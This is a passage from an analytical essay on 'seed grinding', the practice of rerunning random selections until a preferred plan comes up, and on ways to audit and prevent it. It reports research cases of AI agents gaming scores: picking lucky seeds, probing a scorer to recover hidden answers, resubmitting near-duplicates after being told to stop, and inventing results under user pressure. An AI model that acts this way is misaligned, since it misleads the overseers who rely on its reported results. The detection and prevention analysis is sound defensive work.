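The effective n also depends on what the grinder wants. The prompt in the Qwen experiment asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, and all 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). A grinder who wanted a different opening would have gained nothing from the 999 reruns. The answers first differed on his birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". At that rate, a grinder who wanted the second version would need about 125 runs on average. If the main decision of a plan appears in its opening lines, reruns with the same seed may change only the details, and a grinder who wants a different decision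 will need a different seed.

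## Who has a stake in the seed, and what they do with it

A seed chooser has a stake if they prefer one approved option to another. Money is the obvious reason, but convenience, pride or a manager's instructions can matter just as much. A technician who hates working on Sundays has a stake if only some of the approved plans involve Sunday work. A program has a stake in this sense if it tends to keep some results and discard others, whether or not it has anything like wishes.

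Seed grinding requires a stake in the result as well as the ability to rerun the draw, since someone who doesn't care about the result has no reason to rerun it.

### Three kinds of grinder

Some grinders simply want a plan with a higher official score. In the running example, 100 tries raise the chance of the harmful plan from 0.1 to 9.5 percent if that plan has the highest official score. If it has only the 100th-highest score, the same grinder gets it about once in 320,000 selections, so grinding makes the draw much safer. Whether grinding makes the draw safer or more dangerous therefore depends on where the score's errors lie. With a satisficer, someone who cares only about the official goal has no stake in the seed.

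Other grinders have a private preference among the approved options. If that preference is unrelated to the harm, the average risk stays at 1 in 1,000, because one of the 1,000 plans is selected each time and the harmful one is equally likely to be anywhere in the grinder's ranking. But the harm becomes more concentrated when the program selects from the same list many times. With honest seeds, 100 selections include the harmful plan at least once in about 9.5 percent of cases, and usually only once. A grinder with 10,000 tries per selection gets their favorite plan nearly every time. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this favorite is the harmful plan, and if it is, the organization carries it out about 100 times. If the preference is connected with the harm, as in the earlier example of the favored supplier, the average risk rises as well.

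A grinder may also want one rare outcome and not care about the rest. If that outcome is the harmful plan, the grinder brings about the worst case on purpose, with a 9.5 percent chance of getting the plan within 100 tries. If the plan never comes up, the grinder can keep the last result, which is an ordinary draw from the other 999 plans. The chance of ending up with any particular one of those plans falls only slightly, from 0.1 percent to 0.091 percent.

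### People who might grind the seed

The developer of a selection program usually runs it many times before anyone else does. If the real list of plans is already available, the developer might test 200 seeds and leave the settings file on the one that produced the most impressive plan, perhaps regarding this as ordinary tuning. Most developers probably want a higher official score, so the danger comes mainly from flaws in the score.

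An operator runs the finished program and often decides whether a run has failed. Because the result affects operators directly, they are likely to have private preferences about cost, workload and blame.

Contractors have a more direct interest if they stand to earn money from some of the plans. A contractor who also maintains the selection software can act on even a small interest. If one plan in 50 would bring an extra $500 in profit, finding a seed that leads to such a plan takes 50 tries on average, which require almost no effort.

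Affected parties, such as people who live near a proposed building site, seldom choose seeds, but they may get extra tries if the operator redraws after complaints. Suppose a fair draw assigns a noisy facility to one of four districts, and one district has enough influence to force a single redraw if it is chosen. Its chance of getting the facility falls from 25 percent to 6.25 percent, and the chance for each of the other three rises to 31.25 percent.

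An AI system can hold several of these positions at once. It may write the code that sets the seed, run the program, read the result and decide whether to run it again. Its stake can come from its training, from instructions to raise a score, or from hints about what its user hopes to find. AI research agents, language models that write and run experiments on their own, provide the most direct evidence of what such systems do with extra tries.

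### Agents that pick lucky seeds

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes a project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap a method closed between the weak teacher (0) and a strong model trained on correct answers (1).

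Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of questions about which of two chat replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing and model costs. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which it could do without limit.

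Some agents used the service to grind seeds. In what the researchers call an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Since each round began with the previous winner, the gains from selection could accumulate. The agent was using the test questions to choose models, although they were supposed to measure each method independently.

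Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at roughly ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues report that at any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. Part of the reason is that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, so cutting 1,000 tries to 100 removes only a third of the bits.

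A score can also leak more than which seed did best. Agents changed the predicted answer to one question, left the others alone, and checked which version scored higher, which revealed the correct answer. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. As with guided search, the log2(n) limit does not apply.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. The post doesn't report how often agents ground seeds or how much of the 0.97 came from doing so. Luck can't explain the whole result, because the best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding questions. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried a third method with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could be due to chance.

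The agents also used seeds harmlessly. One method trained models with 16 seeds and averaged their predictions after trimming outliers, instead of keeping only the best model.

In a forum discussion of similar research runs, a programmer described a smaller case in which the agent's behavior didn't even serve its stated goal. He had asked Claude Fable to write an algorithm that redraws pictures as polygons while keeping them close to the originals. The agent had 20 submissions and received a score for each on a set of validation images. The instructions stated that the true goal was to do well on a different, hidden set of images and warned against tailoring the algorithm to the visible scores. The last 13 submissions were all variations on one algorithm with different random seeds. A seed that happens to suit the validation images does little for new ones, so the agent used most of its submissions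 to pursue the score it could see.

### Resubmitting the same work

An agent can also leave its own seed alone and make the judge draw again. In August 2026, a research group published three case studies of this kind of automated work on a forum. The group typically gave four to six Claude agents a task and let them run for about 16 hours, and the agents submitted a couple of hundred findings per run. A program scored each submission with a test the agents couldn't see and posted the score on a shared leaderboard. The researchers also occasionally copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve.

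In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. The leaderboard showed steady progress, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. But in the copied conversations, one agent decided that the differences among its best scores were mostly noise, then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, which was essentially best-of-n sampling. The agent explained that it was treating them as independent draws because only its highest score would count in the final comparison, and that without the competition it would have stopped much earlier.

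In another run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post about Claude's influence on the AI safety community, and language models scored the drafts. The same text scored 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. All the agents soon began resubmitting drafts with few or no changes, hoping for a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly improved.

The researchers told the agents to stop and try something new. The agents made slightly larger edits, but their scores did not improve, and they went back to resubmitting. When the researchers changed how the score was calculated, the agents worked out that half of it now came from a simulated debate. They ran practice debates on other models, concluded that the new score was noisy too, and carried on as before. The researchers also gave them a draft that one researcher had written independently. The agents submitted it, got a low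 score and returned to their own text.

A second attempt used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, lasted 16 hours rather than 6, and had no interventions, yet the agents behaved much the same way. One reasoned that submitting an identical copy had almost no downside and might widen its lead.

The remaining run was an accidental comparison. The agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive later training, and they reached the maximum score almost at once, so another draw could not raise it. They built harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked, which made this the group's most successful run. A rerun with one fewer agent went roughly the same way. The tasks differed too much for a clean comparison, but one would expect this pattern if the reward for a lucky score had caused the resubmissions.

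The group cautions that it had told the agents which conclusion the blog post should reach, which may have suggested to them that misrepresentation was acceptable. It adds that the later requests conflicted with the original instruction to maximize the score, and that the agents' explanations are self-reports, which may be false. The group chose three runs as illustrations, so they don't show how common the behavior is.

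None of these agents was running a quantilizer or drawing from an approved set, but the cases show that agents may exploit luck when they can try repeatedly and gain from their best result. Nothing in the accounts suggests that these agents wanted to harm anyone or had any aim beyond a higher score. In the blog-post run, the draws changed the score but not the text, so readers would have got much the same article either way.

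### How often agents cheat, and on whose behalf

No study here measures how often AI agents grind seeds, but one measures a related kind of cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents prediction tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the score on a public test but were useless on hidden data. Two language-model judges classified 57.1 percent of the results as reward hacking, meaning the agent had raised its score in a way that defeated the purpose of the task.

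In the task closest to seed grinding, each label was a coin flip, so no honest method could expect to be right more than half the time. A higher score could come only from fitting the public labels, for instance by trying many predictions against the public score. The judges found reward hacking in 16.3 percent of these results, though they disagreed more here than elsewhere, with one giving 11.7 percent and the other 21.0. The figure leaves out some searching. Agents often used the public labels to compare candidate models, and Prasad and colleagues told the judges not to count this if the final submission performed at chance level on hidden data.

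Half of the runs included an explicit rule against such shortcuts, which reduced the overall cheating rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, with a drop of 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 points more often with the rule. Six of the seven agents also showed in most of their hacked runs that they had noticed the problem. An instruction not to grind seeds would therefore be weak protection, although agents might respond differently to a rule about seeds.

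An agent that has no stake at the start can pick one up from its user. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026) describes a test of Claude Code and Codex, two programs that let language models write and run code. A prompt nudged them toward a study's published result by asking them to try other defensible methods and choose the one that came closest. Overall accuracy did not fall, and Codex's rose from 62.1 to 74.1 percent. But in a case where both agents had correctly concluded that they couldn't complete an analysis, the nudge led them to invent plausible results, filling gaps with numbers from the published paper. A user who hints at a preferred plan might likewise lead a neutral agent to grind seeds without ever mentioning them.

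*Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that agents are programs, so researchers can reset them and replay them on altered versions of the data, an advantage over human seed choosers. An organization could use the same method to check whether an agent has a stake. It could swap the suppliers' names in a list of plans, run the agent again, and see whether it still steers work to the same supplier.

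### Choosing which result to report

The component that chooses among finished results can also have a stake. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. Each uses a language model to pick the most promising of several experiments. That model can see how the experiments did on the test data, which researchers normally reserve for a single final check.

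To find out whether the test scores influenced the choice, the researchers took a set of five experiments from each of 20 projects. In every set, the experiment that did best in training and validation also did best on the test. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment that did worst in training and validation appeared to do best on the test. Each system chose from every set ten times, making 200 choices per version.

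| System and experiment | Chosen with real test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When a high test score made the weakest of five experiments look good, The AI Scientist v2 picked it about half the time. If the experiments had differed only in their seeds, this would have been seed grinding with five tries.

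Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported only the more flattering measure. The bias came from letting the model that made the choice see the test scores. The reversed scores were artificial, and the researchers warn that their methods may miss subtler or deliberate misuse. But the experiment does show that test scores changed the choice, because nothing else differed between the two versions.

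People respond to similar incentives. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a leaderboard that AI companies want to top. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract adds that an unnamed provider made a single model public after 27 private tests, and that this model took second place.

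How much a company gains this way is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of model versions and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper still gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

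Much of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, distinguishes finding a better version from finding one that was lucky with its votes. LMArena considers finding better versions a service that a good leaderboard should provide, and it included only luck in its estimate. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also let the versions differ in quality. Even a real improvement can distort the ranking, because a company that tests 20 versions may overtake one that has better models on average but submits only one.

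The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model to the live site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the best of 20 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

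Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own site. LMArena says every provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, while the researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March 2025. But neither side denies that companies test several versions and publish one, which they can do without ill will toward anyone.

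LMArena's best defense is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so a score that started too high by luck drifts back toward the model's true level. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena also plans to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Nothing similar corrects a plan obtained by grinding a seed, because the organization normally draws once and then carries out the plan.

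## Why the chosen option does not show that seeds were tried

An auditor who suspects seed grinding often has only the approved set, the published seed and the selected plan to examine. Three checks are possible, and they are easy to confuse. An approval check shows that the plan passed the threshold or the verifier. A replay check shows that the program selects this plan from the published seed. A seed check shows that nobody picked the seed from among many.

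### Why a ground selection passes approval and replay

Suppose an official in the running example tries 1,000 seeds and publishes one that leads to the harmful plan. The plan passes the approval check because the program draws only from plans that may be selected, whatever the seed. It also passes the replay check because the published seed leads to it. An honest official's selection would give the auditor the same two results.

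The replay check still has some value because it stops the official from ignoring the program and naming any plan. The official has to find a seed that leads to the plan they want, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. That is a serious obstacle if each try takes a day, but not if it takes a millisecond.

Some programs' random choices can't be replayed. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article about the oversight of automated decisions, discusses the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which puts applicants for immigrant visas in a random order. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a past lottery and get the same winners. The article recommends deriving every random choice from a recorded seed. It treats choosing that seed fairly and proving that the program used it as separate problems.

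Several standards for elliptic curves describe a curve as "verifiably random" if its coefficients come from hashing a published seed. In a 2010 standard, the company Certicom claimed that the parameters therefore "cannot be predetermined". The BADA55 Research Team, whose own rigged curves pass the same hash check, objects that a curve would pass even if its designers had used no randomness to choose the seed.

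An odd-looking result does not prove grinding either. *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the report is improper, because an honest flip sometimes gives tails. In the running example, an honest draw gives each of the 1,000 plans a 1 in 1,000 chance, so any plan it picks was unlikely to be chosen.

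### When repeated selections reveal grinding

An auditor can detect seed grinding from many selections, though not from one, if they know what the grinder prefers. Suppose an official always prefers the plan that makes the least work for the office. For each past selection, the auditor ranks the available plans by workload, with the official's favorite at the top, and notes the percentile of the selected plan. Honest picks average the 50th percentile. If the official always tries two seeds and keeps the result they prefer, the average rises to the 67th.

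The auditor can use a Z test to decide whether an average is suspiciously high. The test divides the difference between the observed and expected averages by the standard deviation that chance would give the observed average. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes it among the standard checks on random numbers.

On a scale from 0 to 1, an honest percentile has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of √(1/12), or 0.289. The better of two has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of √(1/18), or 0.236. Averaging over m independent selections divides both standard deviations by √m, and the average then roughly follows a bell curve. To accuse an honest official only 5 percent of the time, the auditor should raise the alarm when the average exceeds

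0.5 + 1.645 × 0.289/√m.

For an 80 percent chance of detecting the grinder, this threshold must lie 0.84 standard deviations below the grinder's expected average:

0.5 + 1.645 × 0.289/√m = 0.667 − 0.84 × 0.236/√m.

Solving for √m gives

√m = (1.645 × 0.289 + 0.84 × 0.236)/(1/6) ≈ 4.04,

so m is about 16.3, and the auditor needs 17 selections. The alarm then goes off if their average is above about the 62nd percentile.

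More tries per selection make the grinder easier to detect.

| Tries per selection | Average percentile | Chance that one selection raises the alarm | Selections needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 50th | 5% | – |
| 2 | 67th | 10% | 17 |
| 3 | 75th | 14% | 7 |
| 5 | 83rd | 23% | 4 |
| 10 | 91st | 40% | 2 |
| 100 | 99th | 99% | 1 |

The bell curve is a poor approximation for very short records. Averaging the logarithms of the percentiles gives a more sensitive test that can be calculated exactly. This test needs 15 selections instead of 17 to detect two tries, and the same numbers as in the table to detect more.

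A careful grinder can stay hidden much longer. If the official tries a second seed in only one selection out of four, the average rises by about 4 points instead of 17, and detection takes about 295 selections. Detection also takes longer if the auditor's ranking agrees with the official's only well enough to show half the shift, in which case it requires more than 70 selections instead of 17. An official who makes one important decision a year would not make that many in a career.

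Repeated ballot draws exposed something odd in Essex County, New Jersey. The county clerk held draws to decide which party got the first line on the ballot, and one party won 40 times out of 41. The dispute led to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985). According to New Jersey Globe's *The man with the golden arm*, Justice Robert Clifford noted the clerk's "apparent compliance with the statute" but put the odds of such a run at about one in fifty billion. If the draws were fair, even someone who searched the records of 3,000 counties would have only about a 1 in 17 million chance of finding a run this extreme.

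Trying five or six seeds for each draw and keeping the better result would typically produce about 40 wins in 41, but so would any other method of controlling nearly every draw, so the count does not show how the results came about. No single draw could have aroused suspicion, because a fair draw favors each party half the time.

### One selection, or an unknown ranking

A high-stakes selection may happen only once. In a single selection, the alarm goes off 10 percent of the time if the official tries two seeds, hardly more than the 5 percent for an honest official. Even the official's top-ranked plan is only twice as likely to be chosen when the official tries two seeds as when the draw is honest.

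An alarm can still mislead when few people grind, even in the last row of the table, which looks more encouraging. Suppose 1,000 organizations each make one selection, and ten of them try 100 seeds. The alarm goes off for nearly all ten and for about 50 honest ones, so about five out of six organizations it flags are innocent. The table also assumes that the auditor knew the official's exact ranking before seeing the result. In practice, people tend to look for a motive afterwards, and almost any plan benefits someone. In most cases, a single selection is therefore almost no evidence of grinding.

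An auditor who doesn't know the ranking can't calculate the percentiles to average. Guessing the ranking helps little, because if the guess is unrelated to the real ranking, honest and ground selections both average the 50th percentile, however many seeds the grinder tried. The ballot draws avoided this problem because two parties can be ranked in only two ways, whereas 1,000 plans can be ranked in about 4 × 10^2567 ways.

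An auditor who tests one ranking after another will eventually find one that makes an honest official look guilty. With 20 unrelated rankings, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. To lower that chance to about 5 percent, the auditor must test each ranking at the 0.25 percent level. Detecting a grinder who tries two seeds per selection then takes about 37 selections instead of 17, and works only if one of the 20 rankings is right.

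Repeated selections from the same list can reveal seed grinding even without a ranking of the options, because the grinder's favorites recur. With 1,000 equally likely plans, two honest selections match once in 1,000 times. If each selection is the best of 100 tries, they match about once in 20 times, but if each is the better of two tries, they match only about once in 750. If the list changes each time, there may be no repeats to count.

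Cleverer tests are also limited, because text selected by a secret criterion can be computationally indistinguishable from honestly sampled text, as Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) prove in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. But *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists four known schemes of this kind that are detectable, and its own proof of undetectability assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that no scheme can be statistically undetectable, meaning undetectable even to an observer with unlimited computing power. Still, an auditor with ordinary computers can't count on finding a trace in the selected options.

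### Tampering with the generator

Checking the random number generator itself may not resolve these difficulties. Two studies of machine learning software show that such checks are often weak, although both are mainly about a different kind of attack.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied robustness certificates, which give the amount someone could alter an input, such as a photograph, without changing a classifier's answer. A program calculates this amount by adding random noise to the input thousands of times and counting how often the answer stays the same. When the researchers made small changes to the generator that supplied the noise, some certificates overstated the safe amount by up to 81 times.

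According to their abstract, the randomness tests suggested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) failed to detect the attack, but in the full results, three of the 15 tests detected every altered generator when given a million bits of output per test. That is far more than the 100 bits NIST recommends as a minimum for those three tests, and the two alterations hardest to detect showed up clearly only above 100,000 bits. These two were also weaker than the strongest attack, overstating the safe amount by at most 18 and 6 times.

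Prabhu and colleagues examined current software in February 2026. To their knowledge, none of the machine learning frameworks they studied puts its generators through a full battery of statistical tests. Most of the built-in tests check that the same seed gives the same output and that the output is what the algorithm should produce. These tests are useful for checking a replay, but they don't show how anyone chose the seed.

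The frameworks also differ in where the seed comes from. PyTorch normally takes it from the operating system's source of randomness, JAX requires the user to supply it, and Keras uses a fixed text by default. Prabhu and colleagues list fixed seeds and unprotected user-supplied seeds as existing weaknesses. They also describe a privacy library that takes its seed from the clock, so someone who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million possible seeds to check.

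Tampering with a generator changes the distribution of its output, so a large enough sample may reveal it. A seed grinder leaves the generator unaltered, so every seed the grinder tries gives a genuine sequence, and the one the grinder keeps is as good as the rest by any general test of randomness. In the running example, the only thing special about the kept seed is that its first output falls in the interval for the plan the grinder wants, which happens for one in 1,000 honestly chosen seeds. Replacing a weak generator with a cryptographic one, as a tool built by Prabhu and colleagues can do, therefore doesn't stop someone from trying several seeds.

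*Accountable Algorithms* describes a simpler version with coins. A corrupt official flips many fair coins and then decides which flip belongs to which case. Suppose four people apply for two places, heads wins a place, and the flips come up heads, tails, tails, heads. The official can consider the applicants in an order that gives both heads to friends. The coins are fair and the record of the flips is accurate, yet the official has chosen the winners.

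### Evidence from the process

Evidence of grinding therefore has to come from the process that produced the seed. An auditor needs to find out who could see or predict a result before the seed was final, how many seeds they could have tried, and what anyone recorded at the time.

Such facts can limit the number of tries even when nobody can tell from the result whether seeds were tried. Suppose an official had the list of plans for one hour before publishing the seed, each run takes a minute, and the program works on only one machine. The official could have made at most 60 tries, which is 5.9 bits of selection. With ten machines, the limit is 600 tries, or 9.2 bits. If the official could copy the program and the list to a faster computer, neither limit holds.

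A log can miss tries made elsewhere, and it may not be genuine. *Accountable Algorithms* warns that logs are ordinary files that people can rewrite, so organizations often send sensitive ones to a separate system with restricted access. The risk of rewriting matters particularly when an AI agent both runs the selection and keeps the log. The log should cover the seed, failed runs, changes to the software and the order of the options, since each can hide a try.

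Poor records harm honest officials too. *Accountable Algorithms* points out that even an honest official will find it very hard to prove they didn't rerun a program until it gave the desired result, unless the designers planned for such a proof. An auditor who arrives after the selection can't recover evidence that nobody kept, and may have to ask whether anyone able to try other seeds had a reason to do so.

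## Why the seed chooser should have no stake in the outcome

An organization can avoid that question by settling, before the selection, who will supply the seed. The argument for giving the job to someone with no stake has four premises:

1. The 1/q guarantee covers a single draw that nobody chose.
2. Someone who makes n tries can make a harmful result up to n times as likely.
3. Outsiders usually can't find out n.
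4. Someone with a stake has a reason to use their tries.

Outsiders can therefore rely on the guarantee only if the seed chooser has no stake in the outcome, can't predict what a seed will select, or has only one try. Any one of these is enough. A chooser who has a stake, can predict the results and can try many seeds may still be honest, and the draw is then fair, but nobody else has good reason to believe it.

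The first premise also matters outside AI selection. Differential privacy, a way to stop a model from revealing the data it learned from, adds random noise during training. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) explains why engineers can't simply pick the seed that gives the best model. The privacy guarantee depends on an adversary's uncertainty about the noise, and picking the seed by a rule the adversary knows or can repeat reduces that uncertainty.

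The fourth premise is about motives. Many officials with a stake in the outcome would never rerun a draw, but rerunning one takes almost no effort, and some of the AI agents described earlier used spare tries without any apparent wish to harm anyone.

### Publishing the seed, or always using 42

Publishing the seed after the draw lets anyone replay the draw, but a replay can't reveal whether the chooser tried many seeds and kept one that gave a favorable result. Publishing the seed before anyone has seen the plans is better, because the chooser then has no results to compare. However, whoever compiles the list can still rig the draw. If everyone knows on Monday that the seed selects plan 418, the person who numbers the plans on Friday can simply give that number to a favorite.

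The list therefore has to be final before the seed exists, and outsiders need a way to check that it was. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to change the file and keep the same hash. The organization can publish the hash before the draw and the list afterwards, so that anyone can hash the list and compare. Georgia used this method in June 2026 for vote tallies from an election audit. According to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), the state released the tallies and pointed readers to a tweet with the hash, so they could confirm that the file had not changed since the audit began.

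A conventional seed such as 42 has the same weakness as a seed published too early, even though it seems to leave nothing to choose. Python's standard generator turns 42 into a first fraction of 0.6394, so the program in the running example would select plan 640 every time. Anyone who controls the order of the list can put their own plan at position 640. If the list were shuffled first, the number that controls the shuffle would become the real seed.

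Even if the seed is fixed, someone can grind other settings, such as the generator or the rounding rule. People can do this without meaning to. Picard suggests that researchers may search for a lucky seed just by adjusting their model, since each adjustment also changes the effect of chance. He believes many published results in computer vision are overstated for this reason, although his experiment measured only the effect of the seed.

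### Widening the quantile to allow for tries

Designers could accept that some grinding will happen and make q larger to compensate. Let h be the probability of a harmful plan under the base distribution and r the highest risk they will accept. With n tries, the risk is at most nh/q, so they need

q ≥ nh/r.

In the running example, h is 1 in 100,000. To keep the risk at 1 in 1,000, q must be at least n/100.

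| Tries allowed for | Smallest q | Plans in the draw | Average place of an honest pick in the official ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | top 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | top 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 100,000 | top 50% |
| 1,000 | impossible (q would be 10) | – | – |

If a grinder can make 100 tries, keeping the risk at the accepted level requires q = 1, which makes the quantilizer no more useful than plain imitation. With 1,000 tries, a grinder who wants the harmful plan gets it about 1 percent of the time even at q = 1, which is ten times the accepted risk. The only remedy left is a safer base distribution, with at most one harmful plan in a million.

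The wider quantile gives the organization worse plans on average, even if the chooser is honest. The organization also has to know n, the number of seeds the chooser will try. If the designers set q to 0.1 to allow for ten tries and the chooser makes 10,000, the chooser has a 63 percent chance of finding a seed that produces the harmful plan.

A limit on the number of seeds tried can still be useful when something outside the chooser's control enforces it, such as a slow program that runs on only one machine. A limit also helps more against rare harms than against inflated scores. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment with random forests, classifiers that combine many randomized decision trees, on 1,965 datasets. Reporting the best of 100 seeds instead of the average raised AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, by 0.026. Reporting the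 best of five still raised it by 0.012. Cutting the tries by a factor of 20 removed only about half of the inflation, but the same cut would reduce the risk of a rare harmful plan by a factor of nearly 20.

### When everyone has some stake

For an important decision, it may be impossible to find anyone who doesn't care about the result. But a chooser's preferences have no effect if the chooser can't tell which seed would produce the result they want. A contractor who would earn a fortune from plan 418 can safely supply the seed if they don't know the plan's number and can't try again after finding out.

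One way to do this is to hide the list from the chooser. The organization publishes only the list's hash, the chooser names a seed, and the organization then reveals the list. The hashed file should contain a long random string, because otherwise someone who guessed the list could confirm the guess by hashing it. Another is to use a physical process such as dice, which people can watch but not easily steer.

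A chooser who cannot foresee what a seed will select cannot use it to favor an outcome, even if they have a stake in the result. This weakens the claim that the chooser must have no stake. Lack of foresight is also easier to check, because an auditor can find out whether the chooser saw the list before picking the seed but cannot test for hidden preferences.

Even if the list is kept secret, it makes sense to look for a seed chooser without an obvious stake, because the list could leak. If it leaks in one selection out of 20, and one chooser in 20 has a hidden stake, both safeguards fail together in only one selection out of 400. That figure assumes the failures are unrelated, which may be wrong, because someone who leaks the list to influence the draw might well offer the chooser a bribe too.

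### Bribery and the last contributor

An organization can make bribery harder by combining numbers from several people. Suppose three people each give a number from 0 to 999, and the program adds the numbers and keeps the last three digits, with 000 standing for plan 1,000. Even if only one person is honest and picks at random, every plan is equally likely as long as the other two choose without knowing that pick. Whatever the other two numbers add up to, each of the honest person's 1,000 possible numbers leads to a different plan.

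However, if people announce their numbers in turn, the last one has complete control over which plan is chosen and doesn't need to search. If the first two announce 300 and 450, for a total of 750, a third person who wants plan 418 can answer 668, which makes 1,418.

To stop anyone from changing a number after seeing the others, the people contributing to the seed can each combine their number with a long random string and publish a hash of the two. They reveal the numbers only when all the hashes are public. The last person to reveal can still work out the result beforehand and refuse to reveal their number. If the others then leave that number out, the refusal gives that person a second try.

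Several colluders can do much more than one. If ten of them reveal last and choose the numbers 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, they can make their numbers add up to any total from 0 to 1,023 by choosing which to withhold. This lets them get any plan they like, even though the honest contributor's number was random. Hashing all the revealed numbers together, instead of adding them, limits the colluders to 1,024 ordinary tries, which still give them a 64 percent chance of getting the harmful plan. A rule for missing contributions can lower the gain from quitting, but Cleve's theorem limits what any such rule can achieve when half or more of the contributors may cheat.

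With dice, each person contributes a digit in full view of the others. If the person rolling the last digit of a 20-digit seed could control the die, they would have ten seeds to choose from. That choice amounts to 3.3 bits and gives them at most a 1 percent chance of getting the harmful plan. They would also have to work out on the spot what each of the ten seeds would produce.

Choosing the dice rollers by lot makes it hard to plan a bribe. Colorado Public Radio's *Colorado’s First-In-The-Nation Audit Takes The Next Step Toward More Secure Elections* (2017) describes how the secretary of state began the state's first statewide audit of this kind in 2017 with two sports hats, one holding the names of people in the room and the other holding ten-sided dice. A briber couldn't have known whose name would be drawn last, and so would have had to pay many people.

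An outside chooser can also use a public randomness beacon, which publishes new random numbers on a schedule, or a verifiable random function, which produces a number and a proof that anyone can check from an input and a secret key.

### Searching openly

Someone who wants a better plan could also search for one openly, without claiming it was chosen by chance, and report the number of tries. Experimenters use a well-studied version of this called rerandomization. A researcher who randomly assigns people to a treatment or control group may find that most of the older people are in one group. To reduce such imbalances, the researcher can draw K assignments and keep the one with the best-balanced groups.

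Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, calculated what this costs. In their model, the experimenter tests a treatment on N people, then adopts it for everyone if the treated group did at least as well. The payoff is the share of people for whom the adopted policy succeeds. On average, it falls short of the best possible payoff by at most

2√(ln K/N).

With 10,000 participants, the limit is 4.3 percentage points for 100 draws and 5.3 for 1,000. These limits hold no matter how the winning draw is picked, even if outside stakeholders pick the one they prefer.

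That is consistent with the warnings about seed grinding because bad draws are much rarer in a large experiment. Nearly every assignment there gives useful evidence, and seriously misleading ones become exponentially rarer as N grows, so multiplying their tiny probability by 1,000 does little harm. In the running example, 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful however long the list is, so 1,000 tries will probably turn up a harmful one. Experiments also fail with enough tries. Banerjee and colleagues show that when K reaches 2^N, the assignment is essentially no longer random, and the loss does not vanish even in large samples.

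They suggest keeping K no higher than 100 or the number of participants, whichever is smaller. They also warn against redrawing until the groups meet a fixed standard of balance, because so few assignments might meet it that hardly any randomness remains. A safer method is to draw many assignments and pick one at random from the 5 percent with the best balance, which is in effect a quantilizer with q = 0.05.

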